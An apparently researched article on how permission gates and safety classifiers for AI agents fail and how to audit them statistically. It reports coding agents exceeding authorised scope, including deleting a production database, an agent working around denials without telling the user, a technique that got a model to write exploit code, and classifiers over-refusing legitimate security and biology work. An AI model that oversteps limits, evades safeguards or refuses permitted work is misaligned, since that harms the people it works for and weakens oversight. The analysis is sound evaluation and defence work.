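Agents seldom resolve the ambiguity themselves. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five combinations of agent and model on 2,208 requests with no approval step. When the agents acted, they hit a wrong target or exceeded the necessary scope in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs. Vague targets caused most of the wrong-target errors, and signs that a mistake would affect shared or production systems barely made the agents less likely to act. The paper also cites a 2026 case in which an agent working on a test environment for PocketOS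 reportedly deleted the company's production database and backups. Nobody had said that production was off limits, but few people would think that justified approving the deletion.

### Why the makers report far fewer misses

Much of the gap between the lower miss rates (Anthropic's 17% and OpenAI's 9.7%) and the higher ones (81% and 93%) comes from how cases were chosen for each test. Someone had denied or flagged each of Anthropic's 52 actions, so a person could see that each was wrong. AmPermBench's cases came from comparing targets with a list. In one task, the agent may cancel `job-dev-4812-a` but not `job-dev-4812-s`, and someone watching the session could easily miss the mistake.

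The possible harm also differs. The commands planted in Anthropic's study of testers were clearly dangerous, and Anthropic aims the classifier at actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. Cancelling one wrong job in a development queue may not be such an action.

Two other explanations account for less of the miss rate. AmPermBench counts edits that the classifier never saw, but leaving them out only lowers the rate from 81% to 70%. The April test also used an older version of auto mode, but Yang and colleagues still found a 54% miss rate in a much newer one.

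Missing rules seem to explain more of the gap than either. Once the researchers stated the scope, the three products missed between 8% and 26%, roughly the range of the makers' own figures. The actions are different and the samples are small (Claude Code's 8% is 2 of 24), so the agreement may be partly luck. Still, it fits the idea that these critics apply limits fairly well when the limits are stated, but are close to useless at inferring them otherwise.

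Which miss rate applies to a user depends on the request. A vague clean-up request on a system shared with colleagues is closer to AmPermBench's conditions than to Anthropic's. Nobody has published how common such requests are, so neither set of figures gives the miss rate in ordinary use.

### Asking the critic the wrong question

A critic can also apply the wrong standard to the right evidence. In Jing and colleagues' test of authorisation, the content-safety model Qwen3Guard missed 72 of 80 forbidden operations (90%) and blocked none of the permitted ones. Its two error rates add up to 90%, close to the 100% expected from blocking operations at random.

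Five of Qwen3Guard's eight correct blocks came from scenarios about the purpose or category of a request, such as using patient data for research when the permission covers only care. It blocked none of the forbidden operations in the scenarios about revoked permissions, spending limits or handovers between staff. A developer who installed this model as a permission gate would see every legitimate operation go through, and might conclude that the gate worked.

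Codex's critic can detect that an action exceeds the user's permission and still approve it. The critic rates both how well the user authorised an action and how risky the action is. In one of Yang and colleagues' runs with the scope stated, it gave 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions a low authorisation rating. It blocked all 46 of these that it also rated high-risk, but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk. In 15 of those 16 approvals, its explanation mentioned that the action was reversible, limited or small.

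That trade-off may be sensible for a developer working alone, but it is a poor one when the limit protects someone else's property. Losing even one job harms the colleague who owned it. Better models and fuller requests won't fix this, because the critic already judges authorisation correctly. The policy has to specify when lack of authorisation alone is enough to block an action.

### Fixed rules beside the critic

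Fixed rules can enforce some limits without a model's judgement. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested such rules on a simulated airline's customer-service agent. The airline's tools carry out any well-formed request, even one that company policy forbids, such as cancelling an ineligible booking. In 78% of the agent's failures, the database ended up wrong without any tool reporting an error.

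The researchers placed a short program between the agent and the tools. Before each change, it calculates

g(tool, arguments, database state) → allow or reject

The gate uses no model. It reads the booking, checks the proposed change against a rule, and gives the agent a reason if it rejects the change.

With four such rules, an agent running on GPT-4o mini, an old and cheap model, completed 42.0% of its runs correctly, up from 29.6%. A second set of 750 runs per condition on the same tasks gave almost the same gain. The newer GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6% in a smaller test that the researchers haven't repeated. Blocking a forbidden change can help an agent finish its work because the change would have left the booking in the wrong state.

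The rules varied enormously in quality. The researchers checked every block by five candidate rules, the four they used and one they left out (on basic-economy fares), and counted a block as correct if the reference solution also avoided the change:

| Rule | Blocks | Correct blocks | Precision of blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel only eligible bookings | 161 | 161 | 100% |
| Read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 | 78% |
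| Respect the baggage allowance | 42 | 2 | 5% |
| Basic-economy restrictions | 18 | 15 | 83% |
| Never change the number of passengers | 9 | 9 | 100% |

The cancellation rule was the only one whose removal lowered the success rate. In one task, the user gives false information to get a cancellation that policy forbids. Runs with the rules handled this correctly 16 times out of 16, because the cancellation rule checks the booking, not what the user says. Runs without the rules did so at most once in 16. But a fixed rule can also be consistently wrong, as the baggage rule shows.

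Adding a rule alongside a critic can only increase the number of blocks. The rule can catch what the critic misses, but it also adds false blocks of its own. The cancellation rule would therefore be worth adding to almost any critic, while the baggage rule would not be worth adding to any. Rules also add little where the tools already refuse forbidden requests. In a simulated shop with such tools, the success rate was 62.5% without rules and 57.8% with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

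Wahi (2026) argues in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* that fixed rules should have the final say over a model's approval. Wahi bases this on running systems in which one model rewrites another's instructions and a third judges the changes. In those systems, the judge can't overrule a failed mechanical check. Claude Code's hard denies give a weaker guarantee, because the classifier still has to recognise that an action falls into a forbidden category.

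Fixed rules could enforce many of the limits missing from AmPermBench's requests, because those limits concern a target's owner, area or component, which a program could look up. But somebody has to state the limit first, and the program has to work out what the command will affect. This is harder for a shell command, which may build its list of targets while it runs or call a script that does, than for an airline tool that receives a booking number in a labelled field.

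A rule that checks only a command's wording can also let through changes the user didn't mean to approve. In an example from *Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026), a user approves the exact command `git commit -m "wip"`, which saves a set of changes, but the project is set up to add every changed file before each commit. In 9 of 20 runs, the commit included an edit the approval was never meant to cover, although the command matched the approved text.

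Reddy and colleagues limit their method to policies that a program can decide from the current data and the proposed change. They exclude policies that require resolving ambiguity or human judgement. A program can't look up whether "clean up the PR" includes rewriting a branch's history. A team could forbid all force-pushes, but that would also block those a developer had asked for.

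## What do gates suppress that they should have let through?

Quality gates exist to remove text that wastes the reader's time. Gitar built its gate, the Judge, because developers stop trusting a reviewer that posts the same finding twice, answers a question meant for a teammate or mentions internal systems. The Judge also drops replies that add nothing and keeps Gitar's agent from answering every automatic reply from another company's bot. Atlassian's and Greptile's filters mainly target trivial remarks, such as a request for a blank line.

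Judging whether a reply adds anything takes some understanding of the conversation. Gates often rely instead on features that are easier to recognise, such as an opening phrase, an alarming word or the topic, and so block useful replies that share those features with bad ones.

### The audit of Gitar's Judge

When Gitar audited the Judge's decisions in production, it found that the Judge was dropping comments at more than twice the rate Gitar had set as its target. Gitar blamed two of the Judge's rules.

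One rule for acknowledgements made the Judge drop any reply that opened with a phrase like "Exactly!", whatever came next. If a developer asked whether the missing check in `parse_date` also affects the import job, and the agent answered, "Exactly! Rows without a date will crash it too," the Judge would have dropped the warning. Gitar found that it was losing detailed technical replies this way. The Judge now drops a reply only if it is short and the conversation has clearly closed. Length is still a surface cue, but the Judge has to read the thread to tell whether the conversation has closed.

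Gitar's other rule, for edits, was to "keep only the core message", and the Judge removed all personality from the comments it edited. Some developers ask Gitar's agent quick, offhand questions during a review, and Gitar wants the answers to match their tone. Gitar now instructs the Judge to delete only what needs deleting.

Gitar argues for deletion over rewriting because rewriting introduces errors that nobody notices. Deletion is also easier to check. A simple program can confirm that the Judge added nothing by testing whether every word of the edited comment appears in the draft in the same order, while checking a rewrite requires comparing the meanings of two texts. But deletion can still change what a comment means. Cutting the last six words of "This is safe only if the list is sorted" leaves "This is safe", which may be false.

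Gitar doesn't publish the target, the drop rate or the number of useful replies it lost. A high drop rate doesn't prove a gate is wrong, since the agent may have written more poor replies. Gitar says that unit tests, which check small pieces of a program in isolation, can't find bugs like these, and that finding them takes many real conversations.

### Alarming words

A developer who asks how to kill a process wants to stop a program, but a safety classifier that reacts to the word "kill" may flag the request. XSTest, a widely used test set, contains 250 harmless prompts of this kind. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports that its guard model, Arbiter, wrongly flagged 4.80% of them. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports that a later model, LR-Guard, wrongly flagged 4.00%.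 The difference is 12 errors against 10, which is too small to show which model is better.

General-purpose models about the same size as many guards can do far worse. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) took about 200 items from each of seven safety benchmarks, roughly half of them harmful, and asked small models, all given the same instructions, whether to flag each one.

| Model | False-block rate | Miss rate |
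|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 10.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.1% | 26.1% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% |

A developer who replaced Llama with OLMo and kept the prompt would go from blocking most harmless text to missing more than half of the harmful text. Gemma misses about as little harmful text as Llama and wrongly blocks less than a third as much harmless text. The false-block rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because several of the benchmarks include harmless items that resemble harmful ones.

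Llama was also confident when it was wrong. On harmless items, its confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 73 percentage points. If a person reviewed only its low-confidence verdicts, many of its false blocks would therefore remain.

Hu found that models trained as guards gave fewer false alarms than the general-purpose models, although several missed more harm outside the categories they were built for. Still, specialised training doesn't guarantee a low false-block rate. *TRACE* (2026) tested 18 guard models on prompts, reasoning and final answers. In every setting, the ShieldGemma models and LlamaGuard-2 blocked safe content at much higher rates than they missed unsafe content.

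### Advice that takes longer to follow

Atlassian's comment ranker learns from whether the code's author later changed the commented line. That label may undervalue design advice, such as splitting a class or reorganising the data. When Atlassian used GPT-4.1 to sort about 4,000 review comments from its own projects by type, it found that developers resolved 36 to 43% of the AI reviewer's comments on readability, bugs and maintainability. They were less likely to resolve design comments in the same pull request, because those often need broader changes or more discussion.

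A threshold could turn a modest difference between types of comment into the complete suppression of one type. Suppose that 40% of readability comments and 25% of design comments lead to a change, and that the gate posts anything scoring above 0.3. A critic that scored comments only by type would give them 0.40 and 0.25, so the gate would post every readability comment and no design comments. A real critic also scores comments of the same type differently, so the effect would be weaker. The label can also miss design advice that an author followed by changing a different file and leaving the commented line alone.

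The claim that Atlassian's ranker suppresses good design advice is an inference from the label. Atlassian hasn't reported it, and there are other explanations for the lower resolution rate. The AI reviewer may give worse advice about design than about naming. The ranker may also have removed the design comments it scored lowest before Atlassian counted the rest, in which case the true gap is wider than the published one.

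Experienced developers could test the inference by rating a sample of unfiltered drafts without seeing the ranker's scores. If the ranker blocks useful design comments more often than equally useful readability comments, it is biased against design comments. Atlassian could also relabel old comments using several months of later changes across the whole project, retrain the ranker and see whether the scores of design comments rise.

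### Security work that resembles an attack

Safety classifiers can also flag harmless requests because of their topic. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers. These classifiers check users' requests as well as the model's output, so they are broader than an output gate. If one flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user saw a notice.

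Anthropic reported that its classifiers interrupted fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The Hacker News (2026) points out that this figure includes correct blocks, so it is an upper limit on the share of sessions with a false one. But the average covers all users, and the rate could be much higher for people who work in security. If they accounted for 2% of sessions and the classifiers interrupted every one of those, the overall figure could still be below 5%.

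Valentina Palmiotti, a security researcher at IBM, said that Anthropic's Fable rejected anything even loosely related to cybersecurity, including reading a blog post (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026, *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable*). Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch", according to Fortune (2026).

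Anthropic's classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless, a band that *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a "safety margin". The margin reduces the number of harmful requests the classifiers miss, and someone who gets slightly past a classifier is likely to reach only harmless material. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and accepted the extra false blocks so that it could release the model's other abilities widely.

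Anthropic soon made the cyber safeguards even stricter, after Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

Anthropic has also published a list of uses it considers benign, where any block is likely to be a false positive. The list includes debugging, log analysis, incident response and malware reverse engineering (taking malicious software apart to see how it works). Yet on its help page for security professionals, Anthropic warns that its classifiers may interrupt malware analysis and tells users whose work is blocked to apply for verified access.

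Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes safeguards blocking legitimate work during an emergency. In July, an AI-driven attacker broke into the company, which hosts AI models and datasets. Its staff wanted to use language models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, which meant submitting real attack commands. The providers' safeguards blocked these requests, so Hugging Face ran the analysis on GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download. Fortune (2026) reports that the models that refused much of the work were Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Anthropic lists both log analysis and incident response as benign uses.

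*The Safety Penalty*, by Cisco's security research group Talos, uses the Hugging Face case to argue that such safeguards now favour attackers. Talos defines the safety penalty as the friction that arises when safeguards meant for the general public obstruct legitimate security work. After each refusal, an analyst has to go back to doing the job by hand. Talos says that changing models delayed Hugging Face's response, but Hugging Face reports no delay and says its AI analysis took hours where such work usually takes days. Hugging Face also says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Talos advises companies to measure how often their models refuse, but gives no refusal rate.

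Users who say they are authorised may still have legitimate requests refused. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) analysed 2,390 prompts from a competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Models were more likely to refuse prompts that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", or in which the student claimed authorisation, for example by saying "I'm on the blue team" (the defenders). These refusals came from the models themselves, not from a separate gate. In Yang and colleagues' tests of permission gates, stating what the user had authorised sharply reduced false blocks. A coding agent's critic can usually rely on its own user's instructions, but a misuse classifier can't verify a stranger's claim, which an attacker could also make.

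### Is the margin worth its cost?

How much harm a block prevents depends on what the attacker can do instead. Talos argues that attackers can use downloadable models with fewer restrictions, which have closed most of the gap in reasoning. If so, blocking a request prevents little harm, while defenders whose requests are blocked still lose time. Anthropic considers Fable's underlying model better than any other at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, so by its account attackers have no equal substitute for those abilities.

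Anthropic partly accepts Talos's point in its policy. It treats finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find as low risk, but still blocks a large fraction of these requests as part of the margin. In the Amazon case, Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and it blocked the technique anyway. The argument for the margin is strongest where Fable can do something that other models can't, and much weaker for routine defensive work.

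Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Anthropic then consulted experts, rewrote the classifier's rules with detailed exceptions for harmless uses, and retrained it on new data. In Anthropic's tests, the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model fell by about 85%.

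If both versions handled the same requests, the new version allows at least 85% of the requests that the old version blocked. Unless the new version is missing a lot of harm, most of the old version's biology blocks were false positives by Anthropic's later standard. The new version still blocks professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design. Some of that work is certainly beneficial. For example, scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, from toxic components of snake venom.

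The improvement in cybersecurity is harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives in one place and about 60% fewer interventions per Claude Code session in another. Part of the drop came from Anthropic's decision to let the new model look for software vulnerabilities. Allowing requests it had previously wanted to block lowers the number of blocks even if the classifier is no better at telling defenders from attackers.

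### Research on AI itself

Fable 5 launched with another hidden safeguard. Anthropic's documentation said the model would identify requests aimed at developing advanced language models and limit its effectiveness without telling the user. After AI researchers protested, Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible (Willison, 2026). It explained that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, whereas a hidden one can be narrower and cause few false positives. Anthropic concluded that hiding the safeguard had been the wrong trade-off.

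Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, also train and modify language models, so a classifier that judges by topic could block their work along with the work it is meant to restrict. Anthropic didn't say in its statement how often this happened. Its current safeguards create a similar risk. Anthropic blocks requests for Claude to repeat its reasoning word for word because the responses could help someone copy the model, but a researcher studying whether the reasoning is honest might make the same request.

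### Dialect and identity

Researchers documented false blocks linked to language and identity well before today's guard models. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that hate-speech classifiers were more likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive. In 2021, Dodge and colleagues found that word blocklists for cleaning training data removed harmless text by queer people and sex educators. Research summarised in *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) found that African American English is flagged more often even when the text doesn't mention race.

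Commercial filters still have related problems. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent five million queries to five moderation services and found that they often relied on identity terms such as "black" to predict hate speech. The services too often flagged counter-speech (replies that oppose hate), reclaimed slurs and content about Black, LGBTQIA+, Jewish and Muslim people. They also missed coded hate speech. Reliance on particular words would explain both errors, because people often use those words when objecting to hatred and avoid them when expressing it in code.

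*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested three guard models, each with 8 billion parameters, and a blocklist that flags any sentence containing a listed sexual word. All four were run on sentences from the web. The table shows the share of sentences flagged when the text mentioned cisgender or transgender people.

| | Cisgender | Transgender |
|---|---|---|
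| Llama-Guard | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% |
| Blocklist of sexual words | 48.5% | 76.8% |

The rates are high because the comparison used only sentences that at least one of four older filters had already flagged. The last row shows that sentences mentioning transgender people contained a listed word far more often, so part of the gap may come from the guards reacting to sexual vocabulary rather than to the mention of identity. Changing only the identity word in each sentence would separate the two effects.

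Two annotators then judged 500 of the sentences and would have kept 91.3% of those that a guard had flagged. They agreed on 85% of their judgements. The 91.3% figure is not a general rate of wrong blocks, because the sample deliberately included extra cases where the systems disagreed, and the annotators were deciding whether to remove a document from training data, not whether a reply was safe to send.

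The bias also affects critics that judge quality. Reward models are learned critics that score an AI's replies, usually to train it. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found in *Rejected Dialects* that these models matched human preferences 4% less accurately on average for texts in African American Language, and often scored those texts below equivalents in mainstream English. A quality gate that applied a threshold to such scores would tend to block more drafts in the dialect.

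Most coding agents write standard English, so this matters more when an agent quotes a user, drafts a message on someone's behalf or matches the user's way of speaking. Gates that rewrite drafts could also change the sender's voice. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six language models and found that they favour standard English even when the user writes in African American English. A gate that used such a model to tidy up a message could make the same change and still record the message as passed. Gitar's rule of deleting and never rewriting would prevent most such changes, though a critic could still delete a word that looked like a mistake.

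### Why false blocks stay hidden

Developers can see and complain about a bad comment that a gate lets through, but they don't know when it blocks a good one. The bug described in the blocked comment may surface months later, with nothing to connect it to the gate. Because developers can't react to a comment they never saw, a gate that learns from their reactions gets no evidence of its mistake.

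Users can report the blocks they see, but they may not know what caused them. Anthropic's classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations, so text the user never wrote can trigger a block. After a switch to a weaker model, the conversation stays on that model until the user switches back. The original request is still in the conversation, so it may then trigger the classifier again. One false block can therefore affect a whole session, although a count of sessions would record it only once.

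Anthropic asks users to report wrong blocks and uses the reports to refine its classifiers. This misses users who don't bother to report and those who have left. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), an engineer describes asking Claude Code to look for security problems in a product he was responsible for. It found one that needed a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. Anthropic lists fixing an already identified vulnerability as a benign use. Applying for verified access would have meant waiting several days and handing over identity documents, so he finished the job with GLM 5.3, a downloadable model.

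One of Talos's proposals is to automate that kind of move with a program that detects refusals and sends the refused prompts to a smaller, unrestricted model that the company runs itself. The prompts that a provider's classifier rated most suspicious would then go to a model without the provider's safeguards. Talos proposes that each organisation set its own limits instead, so the safety of the arrangement would depend on those limits.

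These accounts show that false blocks drive some people away, but not how many. Even a small number could cancel the benefit of a stricter gate. Suppose a company lowers a permission gate's threshold, which cuts the miss rate from 10% to 5% but annoys some users into switching the gate off. If those users account for a share s of all dangerous actions, and nothing else stops them, the overall miss rate becomes

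0.05(1 − s) + s

This reaches the original 10% when s is about 5.3%. At higher values of s, the stricter gate lets through more dangerous actions than the one it replaced.

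## How can you audit output that nobody saw?

Developers can react to a comment that a gate passes, but not to one it blocks. This problem, called one-sided feedback, also affects spam filters. A user can correct a filter that lets spam into the inbox, but usually doesn't see a real message that went to the spam folder (Chase and Mehalel, *Deterministic Apple Tasting*, 2024).

Complaints are the easiest evidence to collect about a gate, but they cover only the errors that somebody noticed and reported. Suppose a gate makes 1,000 false blocks and 300 misses in a month, and people report 2% of the false blocks and 25% of the misses. The company receives 20 complaints about false blocks and 75 about misses. It would probably decide that the gate is too lenient, although false blocks are more than three times as common as misses.

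Appeals and overrides have the same weakness, since users can only contest blocks they see. In the Codex snapshot described earlier, the agent worked around four of seven denials without involving the user, so at most three could have led to an appeal. Even when a user does override a block, the gate may have been right. In Anthropic's study, testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

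### Why reviewing the blocks isn't enough

Having people read every blocked output would give a company the precision of the blocks, but not the miss rate, because the bad outputs that the gate let through are not among the blocks. Suppose reviewers read all 4,000 of a month's blocks and find that 2,800 were correct. The miss rate is 3% if the gate also let through 100 bad outputs and 50% if it let through 2,800, and the reviewers can't tell which from the blocks alone.

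Reading the blocked outputs gives a close estimate of the false-block rate, as long as most passed outputs are acceptable. With 1,200 false blocks and 96,000 passed outputs, the rate is 1.2% if all the passed outputs were acceptable and 1.4% if a tenth of them were not.

Medical researchers call the underlying problem verification bias. Patients with an abnormal scan usually have a biopsy, which shows whether they really have cancer, while patients with a normal scan rarely do. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a made-up example with 500 patients:

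| Scan result | Patients | Had a biopsy | Biopsy found cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among the biopsied patients, the scan missed 5 of 55 cancers, or 9%. But nine in ten patients with a normal scan had no biopsy, so most of the missed cancers are still undiscovered.

In 1983, Begg and Greenes proposed a correction that assumes patients without a biopsy have cancer at the same rate as biopsied patients with the same scan result. About 67 of the 100 patients with abnormal scans would then have cancer (a rate of 50/75), as would 50 of the 400 with normal scans (a rate of 5/40). The scan therefore missed 50 of about 117 cancers, or 43%.

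The correction works only if the scan result alone determined who had a biopsy, as *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains. If doctors also sent patients with worrying symptoms, the biopsied patients with normal scans would be more likely to have the disease than other patients with normal scans, and the correction would overestimate how many cases the scan missed. An auditor who starts from complaints about a gate has the same problem. Sampling at random from the blocked outputs, and separately from the passed ones, avoids it because only the gate's decision then affects an output's chance of being checked.

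The precision of blocks doesn't need the correction. In an example from Alonzo's paper in the statistics journal *REVSTAT*, 47% of positive test results were right, both among all patients and among those whose disease status doctors had checked.

### What the log has to hold

Reviewers can judge an output only if the software has kept it. Gitar found the faults in its Judge by auditing production decisions, which takes records of what the gate did and why. For each candidate output, including those that passed, an auditor needs:

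- the full candidate output, because a blocked comment may exist nowhere else
- the critic's exact input, after any shortening or cutting, to separate a poor judgement from missing information
- the critic's score and reason, and the action the gate took, with timeouts and unreadable replies marked as such
- the versions of the model and the policy, and the threshold in force, so that errors from an old version don't count against a new one
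- what the agent did next, such as retrying, finding a safer way or giving up

OpenAI notes that ordinary security logs record that a process started or a file changed, but not why. Codex's own logs can help explain why, but they include the user's prompts only if configured to, and without those prompts an auditor couldn't tell what the user had authorised.

AWS warns in *AGENTSEC08-BP02 Output filtering for sensitive information* that audit logs can themselves leak personal data and passwords. It advises companies to run logs through the same filter as every other output, and to record what type of sensitive data the filter found, what the filter did and where the output was going. An auditor can use these records to count the filter's decisions but not to check them, because someone who sees only a masked string can't tell whether it was really a password.

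As a compromise, each time the gate acts, the software could decide at random whether to keep the full record. The audit in the next section needs the full text of only 700 outputs in 100,000, so the company could keep just the score, versions and decision for the rest. But after a serious incident, the full record would usually be missing.

### One audit, worked through

Suppose a gate judged 100,000 outputs in a month, blocking 4,000 and passing 96,000. An auditor draws 200 blocks and 500 passes at random and shuffles them together, so that reviewers don't know which is which. The reviewers, whom this example takes to be right, find that 60 of the 200 blocks were wrong and 2 of the 500 passes were bad. Scaling each sample up to its own group gives:

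- false blocks: 60/200 × 4,000 = 1,200
- correct blocks: 140/200 × 4,000 = 2,800
- misses: 2/500 × 96,000 = 384
- correct passes: 498/500 × 96,000 = 95,616

The two error rates follow:

false-block rate = 1,200 / (1,200 + 95,616) ≈ 1.2%

miss rate = 384 / (384 + 2,800) ≈ 12%

This is the Begg and Greenes correction applied to a gate. Without the scaling, pooling the 700 reviewed outputs would give a miss rate of 2/142, or 1.4%, and a false-block rate of 60/558, or 10.8%. The miss rate would be too low and the false-block rate too high, each by a factor of nearly nine.

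The 12% estimate depends on two outputs. If the reviewers had found one bad pass, the estimate would be 6%, and if they had found three, 17%. For counts this small, the exact binomial interval is more cautious than the Wilson interval used earlier. For 2 in 500, it runs from 0.05% to 1.44%, or about 50 to 1,400 misses, so the miss rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 33%.

Uncertainty about the blocks matters far less. If 60 of 200 reviewed blocks were wrong, the 95% interval for the share of wrong blocks is about 24% to 37%. Across that interval, the false-block rate ranges only from 1.0% to 1.5% and the miss rate from 11% to 13%. If the auditor can review more outputs, the extra reviews should go to the passes.

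Cronin and Vickers found the same weakness in medical studies. In a variant of their example, changing the number of cancers found after a normal scan from two to one cuts the corrected miss rate from 23% to 13%. They also simulated screening studies of 5,000 patients in which 10% had their disease status checked. Such a study measured the test's accuracy about as precisely as a study of 100 patients who were all checked. Screening programmes and gates are both designed to miss few cases, so both tend to produce the small counts that make the correction unreliable.

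### Sampling near the threshold

An auditor can use the critic's scores to choose the 500 passes. Suppose the critic blocks anything that scores 0.5 or more, and 6,000 of the passes scored between 0.2 and 0.5. If the score is informative, most misses should be among those 6,000. The auditor therefore takes 250 passes from that group and 250 from the 90,000 that scored below 0.2.

Near-threshold passes now make up half the sample but only a sixteenth of all passes, so each reviewed output needs a weight. Inverse-probability weighting uses 1 divided by the output's chance of selection, which is the number of outputs it stands for. With the results that an informative score might produce, the calculation looks like this:

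| Critic's score | Passes | Reviewed | Weight | Bad passes found | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 6,000 | 250 | 24 | 15 | 360 |
| Below 0.2 | 90,000 | 250 | 360 | 0 | 0 |

The estimated miss rate is 360 / (360 + 2,800), or 11%. This estimate now depends on 15 bad passes instead of two. The interval for 15 in 250 is 3.4% to 9.7%, or about 200 to 580 misses. If the low-scoring passes contain almost no misses, the range for the miss rate narrows from 2–33% to about 7–17%.

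But finding no bad outputs among 250 low-scoring passes doesn't establish that condition. If a share p of the outputs is bad, the chance of finding none in a sample of n is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 250 reviews, up to 1.2% of the low-scoring passes, or 1,080 outputs, could be bad. Adding these to the estimated 360 would raise the miss rate to 34%.

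Sampling near the threshold therefore measures the errors the critic was unsure about but does little to rule out the ones it was confident about. Some critics are often confident and wrong, as Llama was in Hu's test of small models. To be confident that the low-scoring group contains no more than about 90 misses, reviewers would have to read 3,000 of its outputs without finding a bad one. An auditor can also sample more heavily from types of action where a miss does more damage, such as deletions and uploads.

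The rule of three also applies when an audit finds no errors. If all 500 passes in the original sample had been acceptable, up to 0.6% of the 96,000 could still be bad, and the miss rate could be as high as 17%. Cronin and Vickers describe a published study that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% for a cervical cancer test, meaning no missed cases. One missed case among the women examined would have lowered that figure to 70%.

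### The elusion test

Lawyers use a similar audit called an elusion test. When one side in a lawsuit has to hand over relevant documents, it usually finds them with search terms or a trained model and sets the rest aside. In the test, reviewers read a random sample of the documents set aside. The elusion rate is the share of them that is relevant. It corresponds to the share of outputs passed by a gate that are bad, which was 0.4% in the worked audit, while the miss rate was 12%.

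A low elusion rate can still mean many missed documents. In a 2023 patent case order, published as FindLaw's *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC*, a special master (an official appointed to settle disputes over evidence) examined one such test. Deal Genius had reviewed 2,397 of the documents its searches left behind and found two relevant ones, an elusion rate of 0.08%. Across 662,502 documents, that rate implies about 530 relevant ones, roughly ten times the 54 the company had just handed over.

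One extra search term then found 28 relevant documents, none of which had been in the sample. The special master concluded that the 0.08% could be "misleading" and ordered Deal Genius to review the results of another search. The sample was still sound, because a random sample of that size would contain on average only 0.1 of those 28 documents. A targeted search is much better than a random sample at finding particular misses, but estimating how many there are requires a random sample.

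Conventus Law reports a 2026 comparison of two ways of reviewing documents. Their elusion rates, the share of rejected documents that were relevant, were 1% and 3%, but they missed 12% and 36% of all the relevant documents.

An elusion test can also miss errors because it samples only the documents that the software set aside. According to ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, the workflow that found 64% of the relevant documents had scored 100% on its own elusion test, because the documents it missed had reached human reviewers, who wrongly marked them irrelevant. ACEDS reports that courts in two large cases have refused to accept elusion tests alone and required samples from every group of documents.

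Gates need the same precaution, because some outputs never reach the classifier. On AmPermBench, 51 unauthorised file edits skipped the classifier, so an auditor who sampled only the actions it had passed would have found none of them.

### Letting some blocked outputs through

Atlassian labels each comment by whether the code's author changed the code in response. A reviewer can judge whether a blocked comment was correct, but can't know whether the author would have changed the code. To find out, a company has to post some of the comments its gate would have blocked.

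The payments company Stripe has done this with suspicious card payments, as its engineer Manapat describes in a 2018 talk, *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*. In his example, a model scores each payment and blocks those above 50. When the company retrains the model a year later, with the same method and the same amount of data, it performs much worse. Manapat attributes most of the drop to the first model, which had blocked the clearest fraud and so kept the outcomes of those payments out of the new training data, though fraudsters also adapt.

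The remedy is to release a random 5% of the payments the model would otherwise block. Suppose a million payments arrive and the model would block the 100,000 that score above 50. Of the 5,000 released at random, 4,000 prove fraudulent. Each released payment represents 20 flagged ones, so about 80,000 of the 100,000 are fraudulent. Another 10,000 fraudulent payments scored below 50 and went through. The model flags about 80,000 of the 90,000 fraudulent payments and misses 11%. When the company retrains the model on the released payments, it gives each one the same weight of 20.

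Releasing the same share at every score loses money on payments that are almost certainly fraudulent. Manapat recommends lowering the release probability as the score rises, for example from 30% at a score of 55 to 20% at 65 and perhaps one in 10,000 at 100. Each released payment then has a weight of 1 divided by its release probability, so the company has to log that probability, the original decision and the action taken. The company can set a budget for the fraud it lets through, such as $10,000 a month.

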